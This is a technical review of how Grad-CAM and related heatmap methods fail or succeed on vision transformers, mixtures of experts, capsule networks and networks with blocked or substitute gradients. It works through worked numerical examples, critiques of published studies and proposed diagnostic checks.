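"Grad-CAM on a ViT" can mean many different calculations. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, count well over 100 plausible maps for a standard ViT-B/16, depending on the block, the point within the block and the way of averaging the gradients. They computed many of these for a photograph of a terrier. Some highlighted the dog, some its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. A researcher who tries several versions could publish the most convincing one.

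Wall and colleagues also examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a related method to transformers. Only 26 justified the adaptation or cited earlier work on transformers as its basis. Another 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and 17 cited only a software library, pytorch-grad-cam. Most of the papers didn't fully explain how they computed their maps.

### Why the map can be empty

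Let $z_0$ be the class token after the final block and $z_1,\dots,z_N$ the patch tokens. If the head uses only the class token, the class score is a function of $z_0$, and therefore

$$\frac{\partial S^c}{\partial z_i}=0\quad\text{for } i=1,\dots,N .$$

Every channel weight in Grad-CAM is then an average of zeros, so the whole map is zero. HiResCAM's map is also zero, because the method multiplies each activation by its gradient, which is zero. The patches affected the score, but only through information that the attention step had already passed to the class token.

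Any target layer after the last attention step gives an empty map because nothing passes from the patch tokens to the class token after that point, so the features have to come from before it. A common choice, which pytorch-grad-cam also uses, is the normalised tokens at the start of a block. In the final block, these tokens still supply the keys and values for the class token, so their gradients are generally not zero.

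Wall and colleagues observed nearly blank maps in the final layer of ViT-B/16 and gave the same explanation. *Attention Guided CAM* (2024) also points out that the head is connected only to the class token, and that this token doesn't contain the positions of the patches. Its method for transformers uses attention weights as feature maps instead.

Another way to avoid a blank map is to take the channel weights from the class token's gradient and apply them to the patch tokens. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) uses a similar method, Token-CAM, which needs no gradients. It multiplies the final patch tokens by the classifier's weights to produce maps for training.

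If the head uses only the class token, both kinds of map show values that had no effect on the score. Replacing all the final patch tokens with random numbers would change the map but not the score. The maps are therefore not faithful in this case, though they may still be useful for locating objects, because the class token and the patch tokens pass through the same layers and may represent features in similar ways.

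### Transformers that average their patch tokens

Some transformers have no class token and average the patch tokens before a linear layer. This is the CAM head with tokens in place of cells, so the proof for that head applies here too. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) explains that multiplying each patch token by the classifier's weights gives a class activation map without changing the network. Grad-CAM gives the same map, apart from its ReLU and a constant factor, if it uses the values that go directly into the average.

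The Swin Transformer computes attention within small windows and merges neighbouring tokens between stages, so its token grid shrinks with depth, as in a convolutional network. Grad-CAM can divide the class score exactly among Swin's final tokens, but it can't do the same for VGG-16, which is a convolutional network.

### What attention pooling changes

Conversely, some convolutional networks use attention in the head. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained to match images with their captions. To classify a photograph, it compares the image network's output with the text network's outputs for captions such as "a photo of a cat". Some versions of CLIP use a modified ResNet for the images, with attention pooling in place of global average pooling. The query is computed from the mean of the final feature maps, and the attention weights determine how much each cell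 contributes to the result.

Gradients still reach every cell that receives attention, so the map isn't empty, but averaging the gradients now loses information. Suppose a channel has the value 4 in two cells, and the attention weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The cells contribute 3.6 and 0.4 to the score, for a total of 4. If we hold the attention weights fixed, the gradients are 0.9 and 0.1. Grad-CAM averages them to 0.5 and gives each cell 0.5 × 4 = 2. Swapping the two attention weights would produce the same map.

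This happens for any number of cells. The attention weights sum to one, so their average over $Z$ cells is $1/Z$ however the network distributes them. With the weights held fixed, Grad-CAM produces the map that would be correct if every cell received equal attention.

HiResCAM would give the correct values of 3.6 and 0.4 in this example. In a real network its values would be approximate, because changing a cell also changes the attention weights, and CLIP rescales the result before comparing it with the caption.

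The last attention step of a ViT with a class token works in much the same way, with the class token supplying the query. Choosing a target layer before this step fixes the empty map, but averaging still removes most of the information about which patches the class token used.

This argument favours HiResCAM, but in the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues, HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM on the transformer. It had a worse deletion score and a lower insertion score, at 0.583 compared with 0.637. One possible reason is that gradients in a deep transformer are too noisy to use token by token. If so, averaging them would help by removing noise, even though it also removes information.

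### Tokens that contain information from other patches

Even an exact division of the score among tokens may not show which image patches mattered, because any token in a standard ViT can take in information from anywhere in the image as early as the first block. In a convolutional network, information spreads only a few cells at a time.

Suppose an image has two patches, a bird with the value 8 and sky with the value 0. In the attention step, each patch's token adds the other's value to its own. The bird token becomes 8 + 0 = 8, and the sky token becomes 0 + 8 = 8. If the classification head averages the tokens, the score is 8 and each token contributes 4. Grad-CAM correctly assigns the tokens equal contributions, but when its map is laid over the image, it highlights the sky as strongly as the bird, although all the evidence came from the bird.

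Wall and colleagues warn that repeated attention weakens the link between tokens and positions in this way. How much the link weakens depends on what the network has learned. Skip connections preserve some of each token's original content, and a network can also learn to attend mostly to nearby patches. A ViT's map can therefore be accurate for one image and misleading for another.

### Methods designed for transformers

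Attention rollout tries to trace how information moves between tokens through all the blocks. If $\bar A^{(\ell)}$ is the table of attention weights in block $\ell$, averaged over the attention heads, the method computes

$$R^{(\ell)}=\tfrac12\big(\bar A^{(\ell)}+I\big)\,R^{(\ell-1)},\qquad R^{(0)}=I .$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the skip connection, which keeps each token's own content. The heatmap is the class token's row in the final table, arranged as a grid.

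Rollout never produces an empty map for lack of gradients, but it gives the same map for every class. It also ignores the values that the attention weights multiply, so a token with a weight of 0.9 and a value of zero looks important although it contributes nothing.

Later methods add information about the class. Gradient Attention Rollout does this by including gradients in the calculation. Chefer, Gur and Wolf's 2021 method combines attention gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation, the procedure Relevance-CAM uses to pass the score back through a network.

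Several studies have compared methods of this kind with Grad-CAM on the same transformer, so the architecture can't account for differences in the results. Poolpol and colleagues found no clear winner between Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout. With attention masking, both had a deletion score of 0.336. Grad-CAM had a slightly better insertion score (0.637 compared with 0.621), but Gradient Attention Rollout did slightly better when only the first 30% of the deletion steps were counted. The confidence intervals overlapped in each case. Plain attention rollout did worse than both, with a deletion score of 0.413, though it was at a disadvantage because it doesn't explain a particular class.

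*Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) compared the same two methods on four kinds of transformer, using blood cell images and breast ultrasound scans. Grad-CAM gave more precise maps, and its maps for DINO, a ViT pretrained without labels, were the most faithful.

Chung, Won and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, found that on four medical datasets, plain attention maps generally did better than Grad-CAM, and methods designed for transformers did better than both.

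The choice of adaptation may explain part of this disagreement. Wall and colleagues note that Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in their comparison, used the version of Grad-CAM they had found to work best and gave no formal argument for it. A method that outperforms this version may not outperform the others.

*TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025) shows that the map that matches the target better may not be the more faithful one. The paper tested a network that outlines foot ulcers using convolutional layers and a transformer. Grad-CAM's maps matched the wounds better than attention rollout's did, but the paper reports that rollout was more faithful, based on insertion minus deletion scores for 200 images. When 50 of these images were scored separately, the two methods had equal insertion scores, and rollout had the better deletion score (0.0184 versus 0.0203, where lower is better), but the difference was not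 significant (p = 0.058).

### A lung CT study without faithfulness scores

In *Seeing Isn't Always Believing*, Panboonyuen (2026) compared Grad-CAM on four convolutional networks and a ViT-B/16. The networks classified lung CT slices from 110 patients as normal, benign or malignant. Panboonyuen concludes in the abstract that Grad-CAM is much less faithful for the transformer and attributes this to non-local attention, meaning attention between distant parts of the image.

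The paper's results don't support this conclusion. Panboonyuen defines measures of localisation, faithfulness and consistency, but reports no values for any of them. The published scores measure only how well and how fast the networks classified the scans. The only other evidence is example maps for ten slices. Panboonyuen writes that the ViT's maps pinpointed malignant regions, while those of ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 were diffuse and DenseNet-161's often highlighted the edge of the image.

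These example maps don't show that Grad-CAM is more faithful on the ViT either. A diffuse map might correctly show that a ResNet used a large area. Panboonyuen also doesn't name the ViT's target layer, which could strongly affect the map.

### A wafer audit that changes the network and the method together

Jia, Zhao and Li did measure faithfulness in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026). They trained four networks, three times each, to recognise nine defect patterns in images of semiconductor wafers. The images are 64 pixels wide and mark which chips failed.

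One study used attention rollout to explain a small ViT and Grad-CAM to explain three other networks. The average deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.211 for the ViT, 0.432 for Swin-Tiny, 0.495 for a ResNet-18 with added attention modules, and 0.525 for DenseNet-121. Because the network and the explanation method changed together, these figures can't show whether Grad-CAM works better on one architecture than on another.

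Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they compared network-method pairs, and they ran further tests to separate the effect of the network from that of the method. The table shows deletion scores for one trained copy of each network. For the first two columns of scores, they replaced pixels with zero, which stands for the background in these images, and for the third they blurred the pixels. For the last column, they again replaced pixels with zero, but used a second dataset of industrial product photographs.

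| Network and method | Wafers, zero | Wafers, zero, random order | Wafers, blur | Product photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.693 | 0.770 |
| ViT-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.492 | 0.480 | – | – |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.700 | 0.509 |
| ResNet-18 with attention, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.559 | 0.413 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.681 | 0.671 |

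Grad-CAM did little or no better than a random order on the wafers, even on the convolutional networks. Coarse grids probably explain much of this. Swin-Tiny's final grid had only 2 by 2 cells for these small images, and the standard versions of ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 shrink an image by the same factor. The ViT had a 16 by 16 grid. A map based on four cells can do little more than rank the quarters of the wafer, and the ResNet's maps showed nearly the same blob in the upper left for all nine classes.

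Grad-CAM on ViT-Tiny should have been the most useful comparison, because only the method changes. Grad-CAM scored close to random, and Jia and colleagues conclude that rollout's advantage comes from the method rather than the architecture. However, they used the last encoder layer as the target, and their example map is blank, which they describe as expected for a non-convolutional network.

The zero-gradient problem would produce this result, because a blank map doesn't rank the pixels and would likely score close to random. Jia and colleagues report checking that the gradients were not zero for the two convolutional networks, but don't report the same check for the ViT. If the ViT's gradients were zero, the test shows only that they chose an unsuitable target layer, and Grad-CAM might have done much better with features from before the last attention step. Their estimate that about 42%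 of rollout's advantage comes from using the attention weights directly also depends on this result.

The main ranking did not hold in the other tests. With blurring, Grad-CAM on the ResNet came first instead of rollout on the ViT. On the second dataset, of product photographs, rollout scored worst of the four main pairs. The tests on it also used pretrained networks and a different task, so we can't tell which change reversed the order.

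RISE, which applies random masks to the image, had deletion scores between 0.091 and 0.130 on all four networks for the wafers, so in the convolutional networks it found important pixels that Grad-CAM had missed. On the product photographs, however, Grad-CAM did better than RISE on Swin-Tiny and both convolutional networks. Jia and colleagues see this as evidence that Grad-CAM suits networks that keep a spatial grid, whether or not they use attention. That fits the mathematics for Swin's averaging head, but the experiment used only one trained copy of each network.

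### Ninety versions of three convolutional networks

Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, avoided pairing each network with a different method. They trained VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny on ten sets of 80 ImageNet classes, then analyzed 90 versions of the networks, taken from three of these sets and ten stages of each training run. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design features from transformers, but the study included no transformers, so it can't show whether Grad-CAM fails on them.

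The researchers applied Grad-CAM and CRAFT to all 90 versions. CRAFT breaks a layer's feature maps into recurring patterns, called concepts, and estimates how much each one affects the prediction. They conclude that explanations were more faithful for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny than for VGG-16, especially as accuracy rose, but they base this on tests of CRAFT that removed important concepts. For Grad-CAM, they measured the correlation between the map's values and the change in the prediction after removing features. This correlation had no consistent relationship with accuracy in any of the three networks.

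When images were slightly altered, Grad-CAM's maps changed most for VGG-16 and least for ConvNeXt-Tiny. For VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the maps became less stable as the networks became more accurate. Stability is useful, but it doesn't show that a map is faithful, since a map that never changed would be perfectly stable whatever the classifier relied on.

Göller and colleagues describe the three networks as increasingly complex, but their heads also differ. VGG-16 has several fully connected layers, ResNet-50 has the CAM head, and ConvNeXt-Tiny normalises the averaged features before its linear layer. Any difference between their Grad-CAM maps could come from the head, the earlier layers or both.

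### Is non-local attention the cause?

None of these three studies tests whether non-local attention makes Grad-CAM less faithful. Panboonyuen assumes it, and Göller and colleagues didn't study transformers. The wafer audit includes a ViT, which uses global attention, and Swin-Tiny, which uses attention within windows. But those networks also differ in their grids, heads and number of parameters, and the only Grad-CAM map shown for the ViT was blank.

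Results from other studies of transformers with global attention are mixed. Grad-CAM's maps for ViT-B/16 failed to distinguish between classes of artificial birds, but its maps for the breast MRI transformer clearly beat a random order and did best when they explained a single class. Grad-CAM can therefore give useful, class-specific maps for a network with global attention, at least on some tasks.

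A direct test would be to train several transformers that differ only in the maximum distance over which two patches can exchange information, with the same grid, the same averaging head and similar accuracy. Removing patches by attention masking would then show whether Grad-CAM's faithfulness scores get worse as that distance grows. Comparing a class token with an averaging head would show how much of the problem comes from the way the network produces its class score.

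## Networks that gate, reroute or block their features

Grad-CAM isn't limited to convolutional networks, but it doesn't work on every architecture either. It can divide Swin's class score exactly, although Swin isn't a convolutional network, so *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) is too narrow in limiting it to differentiable convolutional models. Some networks block or replace the gradients that Grad-CAM relies on, so *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) is wrong to call it architecture-agnostic just because it doesn't need CAM's global average pooling.

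Grad-CAM needs three things from a network:

- Each cell of the target layer's grid corresponds to a known part of the image.
- A differentiable path leads from the grid to the class score.
- All the evidence crosses the target layer on its way to the score.

Selvaraju and colleagues allowed Grad-CAM to use any differentiable output in place of the class score. In VGG-16, their main test network, the layers form a single chain, so all the evidence passes through the last convolutional layer.

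Software doesn't normally check these requirements. In a vision transformer with a class token, the map is empty if the target layer comes after the last attention step, so the fault is obvious. Most other violations produce a heatmap that looks normal.

### Evidence that bypasses the target layer

In a ResNet, part of the evidence can bypass the target layer through a skip connection. Suppose the skip connection contributes 5 in one cell and 0 in another, the convolutional branch contributes 1 and 2, and the class score is the sum of all four numbers, 8. Grad-CAM gives the cells 6 and 2 if the map is taken after the addition, but 1 and 2 if it is taken inside the branch. The branch map therefore shows the second cell as brighter, although the first contributed three times as much to the score. The gradients in the branch are correct, but the map leaves out the 5 points that came through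 the skip connection.

The same thing happens if a network combines a scan with the patient's age. No heatmap of the scan can show how much the age contributed.

A mixture of experts is a network with several sub-networks, called experts, and a gate that sets how much each contributes. *Cross-Architectural Mixture-of-Experts with Adaptive Soft Routing for Plant Leaf Disease Classification* (2026) combines an EfficientNet-B0, a DenseNet-121 and a Swin-Tiny in this way. In its example maps of potato leaves, Swin-Tiny's highlights were more diffuse than those of the other experts, and EfficientNet-B0's fell partly on less relevant leaf edges. The maps for the whole model looked more coherent than those for any single expert, and the paper concludes from this that the gate combines complementary features. The evidence is only qualitative, and a map that combines three experts would tend to look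 smoother even if the gate weighted them arbitrarily.

Maps of separate experts also don't show how much each expert contributed. Suppose the gate gives one expert a weight of 0.9 and another 0.1, and each expert's map has a maximum of 10. The experts contribute 9 and 1 to the score at those points, but after rescaling, both maps are equally bright there. To combine the maps correctly, we would have to multiply each unscaled map by its gate weight and add the results. The combined map would still leave out the evidence that determined the gate weights.

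*Enhancing the "Immunity" of Mixture-of-Experts Networks for Adversarial Defense* (2024) computes a Grad-CAM map inside each expert, at the last convolutional layer whose grid is larger than 8 by 8. Each map explains that expert's output, not the mixture's. Training uses the maps to encourage the experts to learn different features, with the goal of a distinct heatmap from each. If training makes the maps differ, their differences are no longer independent evidence that the experts use different parts of the image. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people can deliberately make a network's Grad-CAM maps misleading.

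Other mixtures choose experts separately for each patch. In *Mixture of Experts in Image Classification* (2024), a ViT with eight experts used an average of seven per image, and a ConvNeXt with eight used six. With 32 experts, the ConvNeXt used 15.8. A map computed inside one expert would therefore omit most of the experts involved. It would also have gaps where the router sent patches to other experts, and a reader could mistake these gaps for regions that didn't matter. Computing the map at a layer after the network recombines the experts' outputs avoids both problems.

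### Hard routing

Even a map of the recombined features can miss the evidence behind a discrete choice. Suppose the class score depends on two features from different channels and different parts of the image, with values $a$ and $b$. The score is $3a$ if $b$ exceeds 1, and 0 otherwise. At $a=2$ and $b=1.5$, the score is 6. A slight change in $b$ leaves it at 6, so the gradient for $b$ is 0 and Grad-CAM leaves that part of the image dark. Yet removing $b$ lowers the score from 6 to 0, just as removing $a$ does.

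This resembles saturation, but integrated gradients doesn't fix it. If both features rise together from zero, $b$ passes 1 two thirds of the way along. After that, the gradient for $a$ is 3, so $a$ gets 2 × 3 × 1/3 = 2. The gradient for $b$ is 0 on both sides of the threshold, so $b$ gets nothing. The other 4 points come from the jump in the score when the gate opens, which the gradients don't capture. The Shapley values are 3 for each feature, because neither produces a score without the other.

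A gate doesn't have to be strictly discrete to cause this problem. Suppose we replace the threshold with a smooth switch:

$$S=\frac{3a}{1+e^{-k(b-1)}} .$$

The number $k$ controls how sharply the gate opens. The table compares $b$'s credit (gradient times value) with the fall in the score when $b$ is removed. As before, $a=2$ and $b=1.5$.

| Gate | Score | Credit for $b$ | Fall when $b$ is removed |
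|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | 3.73 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| $k=10$ | 5.96 | 0.60 | 5.96 |
| $k=20$ | 6.00 | 0.01 | 6.00 |
| Hard threshold | 6.00 | 0 | 6.00 |

With a gentle gate, the gradient describes the effect of $b$ almost perfectly. With a sharp one, it misses nearly all of it.

Many mixtures of experts have a gate that is partly soft and partly hard. The router computes a probability for each expert, keeps the experts with the highest probabilities and multiplies their outputs by those probabilities. Gradients flow through the multiplication but not through the choice of experts. If the network keeps only one expert and rescales its probability to 1, no gradient reaches the router. These conclusions follow from how the gate is calculated and don't measure how much evidence Grad-CAM misses in a trained vision model.

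### Capsule networks

Capsule networks route their features gradually, without a hard choice. A capsule is a short list of numbers that represents an object or one of its parts. Its length indicates how likely the object or part is to be present, and its direction describes properties such as its pose. Each low-level capsule $u_i$ predicts the content of each class capsule $j$ by multiplying its own values by a learned matrix:

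$$\hat u_{j|i}=W_{ij}u_i,\qquad s_j=\sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat u_{j|i} .$$

The network repeats the sum several times. After each round, it raises the routing weight $c_{ij}$ if the prediction $\hat u_{j|i}$ agrees with the class capsule's current content. Finally, it compresses the length of $s_j$ to a value below 1 and uses that length as the class score.

Gu and Tresp (2020), in *Interpretable Graph Capsule Networks for Object Recognition*, write that Grad-CAM "cannot be trivially applied" to capsule networks because of their repeated routing. They think only methods that use gradients at the pixels can be applied directly. *HistoSegCap* (2024), a paper on tissue images, makes the same argument, and *Evaluating Generalization Ability of Convolutional Neural Networks and Capsule Networks* (2019) calls Grad-CAM unsuitable for capsule models.

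Grad-CAM can still produce a map for a capsule network, because every routing step is differentiable, but the map is not necessarily accurate. In *Multi-Scale Fruit Capsules*, Chattoraj, Pratiher and colleagues (2026) used Grad-CAM to explain a network that recognises fruit, sending the gradient from the class capsule back to the convolutional capsule layer.

The compression step makes the gradients tiny when the network is confident, but it shrinks all the gradients for a class by the same factor, so rescaling the map undoes the effect. Averaging the gradients is a more serious problem. In the capsule networks that Gu and Tresp describe, every low-level capsule has its own matrix, so the network can treat the same feature differently in different places, as a flattened head does. Grad-CAM loses these differences because it gives each channel a single weight. Some software may also block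 gradients through the earlier routing rounds, in which case the map would leave out part of the effect of agreement between capsules.

Chattoraj and colleagues found that their network's maps covered whole fruits, while DenseNet's concentrated on the edges. They took this as evidence that their network's higher accuracy was not an artefact of the data. On their most difficult dataset, their network's accuracy was 98.28%, compared with 95.61% for DenseNet-201.

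The maps can't support that conclusion, because the researchers judged them by eye without testing their faithfulness. DenseNet may have recognised the fruit by its edges, in which case its maps would be correct. The two networks also have different heads, so Grad-CAM could be accurate for one and inaccurate for the other.

Two alternatives use the routing weights directly. The 2019 paper traces which low-level capsules contributed to the high-level ones and draws the resulting probabilities on the grid, without computing gradients. Gu and Tresp replace routing with an attention step and use its weights as the heatmap. Like attention rollout, both methods can highlight a capsule that contributes almost nothing, because its weight is large but its values are close to zero.

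### Blocked gradients

A stop-gradient operation passes a value forward unchanged but sets its gradient to zero on the way back. Developers use it during training to stop some data from changing part of a network. If it is still active when someone computes a heatmap, the blocked features disappear from the map.

For example, suppose the class score is $a+b$, with $a=2$ and $b=4$, and a stop-gradient operation follows $b$. The score is 6, but backpropagation gives a gradient of 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, so the map shows only $a$ and omits two thirds of the score. Unlike with hard routing, a small change in $b$ does change the score here, so the computed gradient of zero is wrong.

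*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) presents a training method based on this operation. The method multiplies the gradients by masks that depend on the training example, so that different kinds of data train different parts of the network. The masks affect only the backward pass, so they don't change the network's output.

Cloud and colleagues trained a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They routed the gradients for the first 50 classes to half of the channels in the last feature maps, and the gradients for the other 50 to the remaining channels. They also penalised large activations. The method strongly separated the two groups of classes, but accuracy fell considerably.

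There seems to be no published test of Grad-CAM on a network trained this way, so the following is analysis. The main question is whether the masks are still in place when Grad-CAM computes the map.

If the developer removes the masks after training, they cause no problem for Grad-CAM. The masks influenced what the weights learned, but the finished network computes its scores and gradients in the ordinary way. The ResNet's feature maps go straight into pooling and a linear layer. If the pooling is the usual global average, Grad-CAM divides the class score exactly among the cells of the last convolutional layer.

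If the masks remain, the result depends on where the software reads the feature maps. In the sample code by Cloud and colleagues, a layer first computes its activations, called `act`, and then combines them with a gradient-blocked copy:

$$x = m\cdot \texttt{act} + (1-m)\cdot \text{stopgrad}(\texttt{act}) .$$

$x$ has the same value as `act` for any mask $m$, but the gradient at `act` is $m$ times the gradient at $x$. Suppose half of the channels add 5 to a class score and the other half add 3, and the mask is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. A map taken from $x$ shows both contributions, provided no later layer has a mask, while a map taken from `act` shows only the contribution of 5.

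Masks can also have values other than 0 and 1. In an experiment with a language model, Cloud and colleagues set some mask values to −0.75 to make parts of the network unlearn certain data. If a similar mask remained in an image classifier, a contribution of 4 would appear as −3, so evidence for the class would look like evidence against it.

In an online discussion of *Gradient Routing*, the researchers say masking parameters can work much better than masking activations. A parameter mask changes only how the weights are updated, so it would not affect Grad-CAM even if it stayed in place, as long as gradients still flow normally through the activations.

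### Substitute gradients

Some networks round their features to a few permitted values, for example to save memory. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, which would make training impossible. Developers often solve this with a straight-through estimator, which rounds values on the forward pass but treats rounding as having a derivative of 1 on the backward pass. The resulting gradient is a useful substitute, but it is not the derivative of the function the network computes.

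Suppose a network rounds the values in two cells to the nearest whole number, adds them, and multiplies the sum by four to get a score. Values of 0.6 and 0.4 become 1 and 0, so the score is 4 and comes entirely from the first cell. The straight-through gradient is 4 for both cells. A map that uses the values before rounding therefore gives the cells 2.4 and 1.6, making the second cell two thirds as bright as the first although it contributed nothing to the score.

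Placing the target layer after the rounding step avoids this error. The cells then contain 1 and 0, the gradient of 4 is a real derivative, and the map correctly gives the cells 4 and 0. Networks that replace each list of features with the closest entry in a fixed table have the same problem, which can be solved the same way if no further substitution follows.

The substitute derivative isn't always worse than the real one, which would give an empty map for layers before the rounding step. But a map made with the substitute describes a hypothetical network that doesn't round, and that network could differ greatly from the real one.

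### Features that move

Token pruning speeds up transformers by discarding patches, and token merging does so by combining similar ones. Both can break the match between tokens and image positions. Wall and colleagues point out that researchers arrange tokens in a grid only for display, which doesn't mean the transformer represents them that way.

Suppose an image is divided into a 3 by 3 grid of patches, numbered 1 to 9 row by row, and the network keeps only patches 3, 5, 6 and 9. Software that expects a square grid may arrange these four tokens as 2 by 2. Patch 3, from the top right, then appears at the top left of the heatmap, and patch 6, from the right edge, appears at the bottom left. If a dog on the right produced the entire score, much of the highlighting would fall on the left. To avoid this, the software has to record each token's original position and use it to draw the heatmap.

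Even when the positions are correct, a value of zero at a discarded patch doesn't mean that the patch had no effect, because it may already have passed information to other tokens. The decision to discard it is also a form of hard routing. If the network merges two patches, the map can show the merged token's contribution but not how much came from each patch. The error is small if the patches were nearly identical, which is usually why the network merged them.

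Learned warping causes similar errors in convolutional networks. Some layers shift their sampling points to follow an object, so a cell in the centre of the grid may contain features from the right side of the photograph. Standard upsampling would still place that cell's highlight in the centre. These points about pruning, merging and warping come from analysis, and the size of the errors would have to be measured on trained networks.

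### Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM

When the gradients are missing or wrong, two established alternatives compute the channel weights without them. As Eshghi and colleagues describe it, Score-CAM enlarges each feature map, uses it to mask the image and runs the network on the result. The class score for the masked image determines the channel's weight. Ablation-CAM's weights, as *Cluster-CAM* (2023) gives them, are

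$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{S^c-S^c_{\setminus k}}{S^c},$$

where $S^c_{\setminus k}$ is the score without feature map $k$.

In the stop-gradient example, with $a=2$ and $b=4$ in separate channels, Ablation-CAM detects both features because it measures the real change in the score. The weights are 2/6 and 4/6. Multiplying them by the feature values gives about 0.67 and 2.67, so $b$ looks four times as important as $a$ although it contributed only twice as much. This happens because a feature's strength enters the formula twice, once in the weight and once in the feature map. Dividing each fall in the score by the sum of the feature map's values, instead of by the class score, gives the correct values of 2 and 4.

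Ablation-CAM also detects the gate in the hard-routing example. With the corrected weights, $a$ and $b$ each get 6, the amount the score falls when either is removed. But Ablation-CAM fails if a second feature can open the same gate. Removing either feature alone leaves the gate open and the score unchanged, so both get a weight of zero.

Score-CAM masks the image, which can make the router send patches to different experts. The resulting weights may then reflect a route that the network didn't use for the original image. Eshghi and colleagues warn more generally that methods of this kind can be sensitive to how the mask is designed.

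Both methods are slow. *Cluster-CAM* reports that they need hundreds or even thousands of forward passes. The last layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, so Score-CAM has to process 2,048 masked images to explain one photograph. Ablation-CAM needs as many measurements, but it can reuse the feature maps and rerun only the head, which takes much less computation. *Soft-CAM* (2025) describes a trade-off between this computation and the problems of gradients, such as saturation.

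Both methods still give each channel a single weight for the whole image, so they also highlighted the dead zone in the masked VGG-16. They use the same grid as Grad-CAM, so they can't show evidence that bypasses the target layer or correct the position of displaced features.

### Checks for an altered network

In any network with gates, branches or blocked gradients, it helps to check whether the gradient at the target layer is zero. It is best to check each branch or group of channels separately, because large gradients in one can hide missing gradients in another. A zero gradient can come from a software error, saturation or hard routing, and in each case the map can't show whether the affected features mattered.

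The reported gradients should also agree with small measured changes. Let $A$ be the feature maps, $D$ a random pattern of changes and $\varepsilon$ a small number. After running the rest of the network on the altered feature maps, we can compare the two sides of

$$\frac{S^c(A+\varepsilon D)-S^c(A)}{\varepsilon}\approx\sum_{i,j,k}\frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}D^k_{ij} .$$

The right-hand side uses the gradient from backpropagation. A persistent difference between the two sides suggests a stop-gradient operation or a substitute derivative. Random training features such as dropout must be off. It also helps to try several values of $\varepsilon$, because a large change may cross a threshold and a very small one may be lost to rounding errors.

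This comparison can't detect hard routing, because the reported and measured changes are both zero. To detect it, we need to remove whole cells from the target layer and measure how far the score falls. Removing highlighted cells shows whether they matter, but we also have to remove dark cells to find out whether the map has missed something. In the hard-routing example, removing the highlighted feature lowers the score, as the map predicts, and only removing the dark one reveals the error. Removing cells in groups as well as one at a time helps to find evidence that has a backup elsewhere.

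The table lists a suitable test for each fault.

| Fault | Do small changes agree with the gradient? | Test that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass | Yes | Set the whole target layer to zero and see whether the score still differs between images |
| Hard routing | Yes, except at the threshold | Remove dark cells |
| Stop-gradient | No | Compare small changes with the gradient |
| Straight-through estimator | Usually not | Compare small changes with the gradient |
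| Moved features | Yes | Change one part of the image and see which grid cells change most |

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* recommends reporting the target layer, scrambling the weights or labels, running deletion and insertion tests, and comparing the maps with expert annotations. These checks are worth doing, but they may not detect the faults described here. For example, if a stop-gradient operation blocks the gradient to half of the channels, scrambling the weights still changes the map computed from the other half, so Grad-CAM would pass the scrambling test.

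If the gradients are unusable, the removal test can provide a heatmap instead. Removing each cell in turn and recording how much the score falls gives every position its own value. For a 7 by 7 grid, this takes 49 runs of the head, far fewer than the 2,048 that Ablation-CAM needs on ResNet-50.
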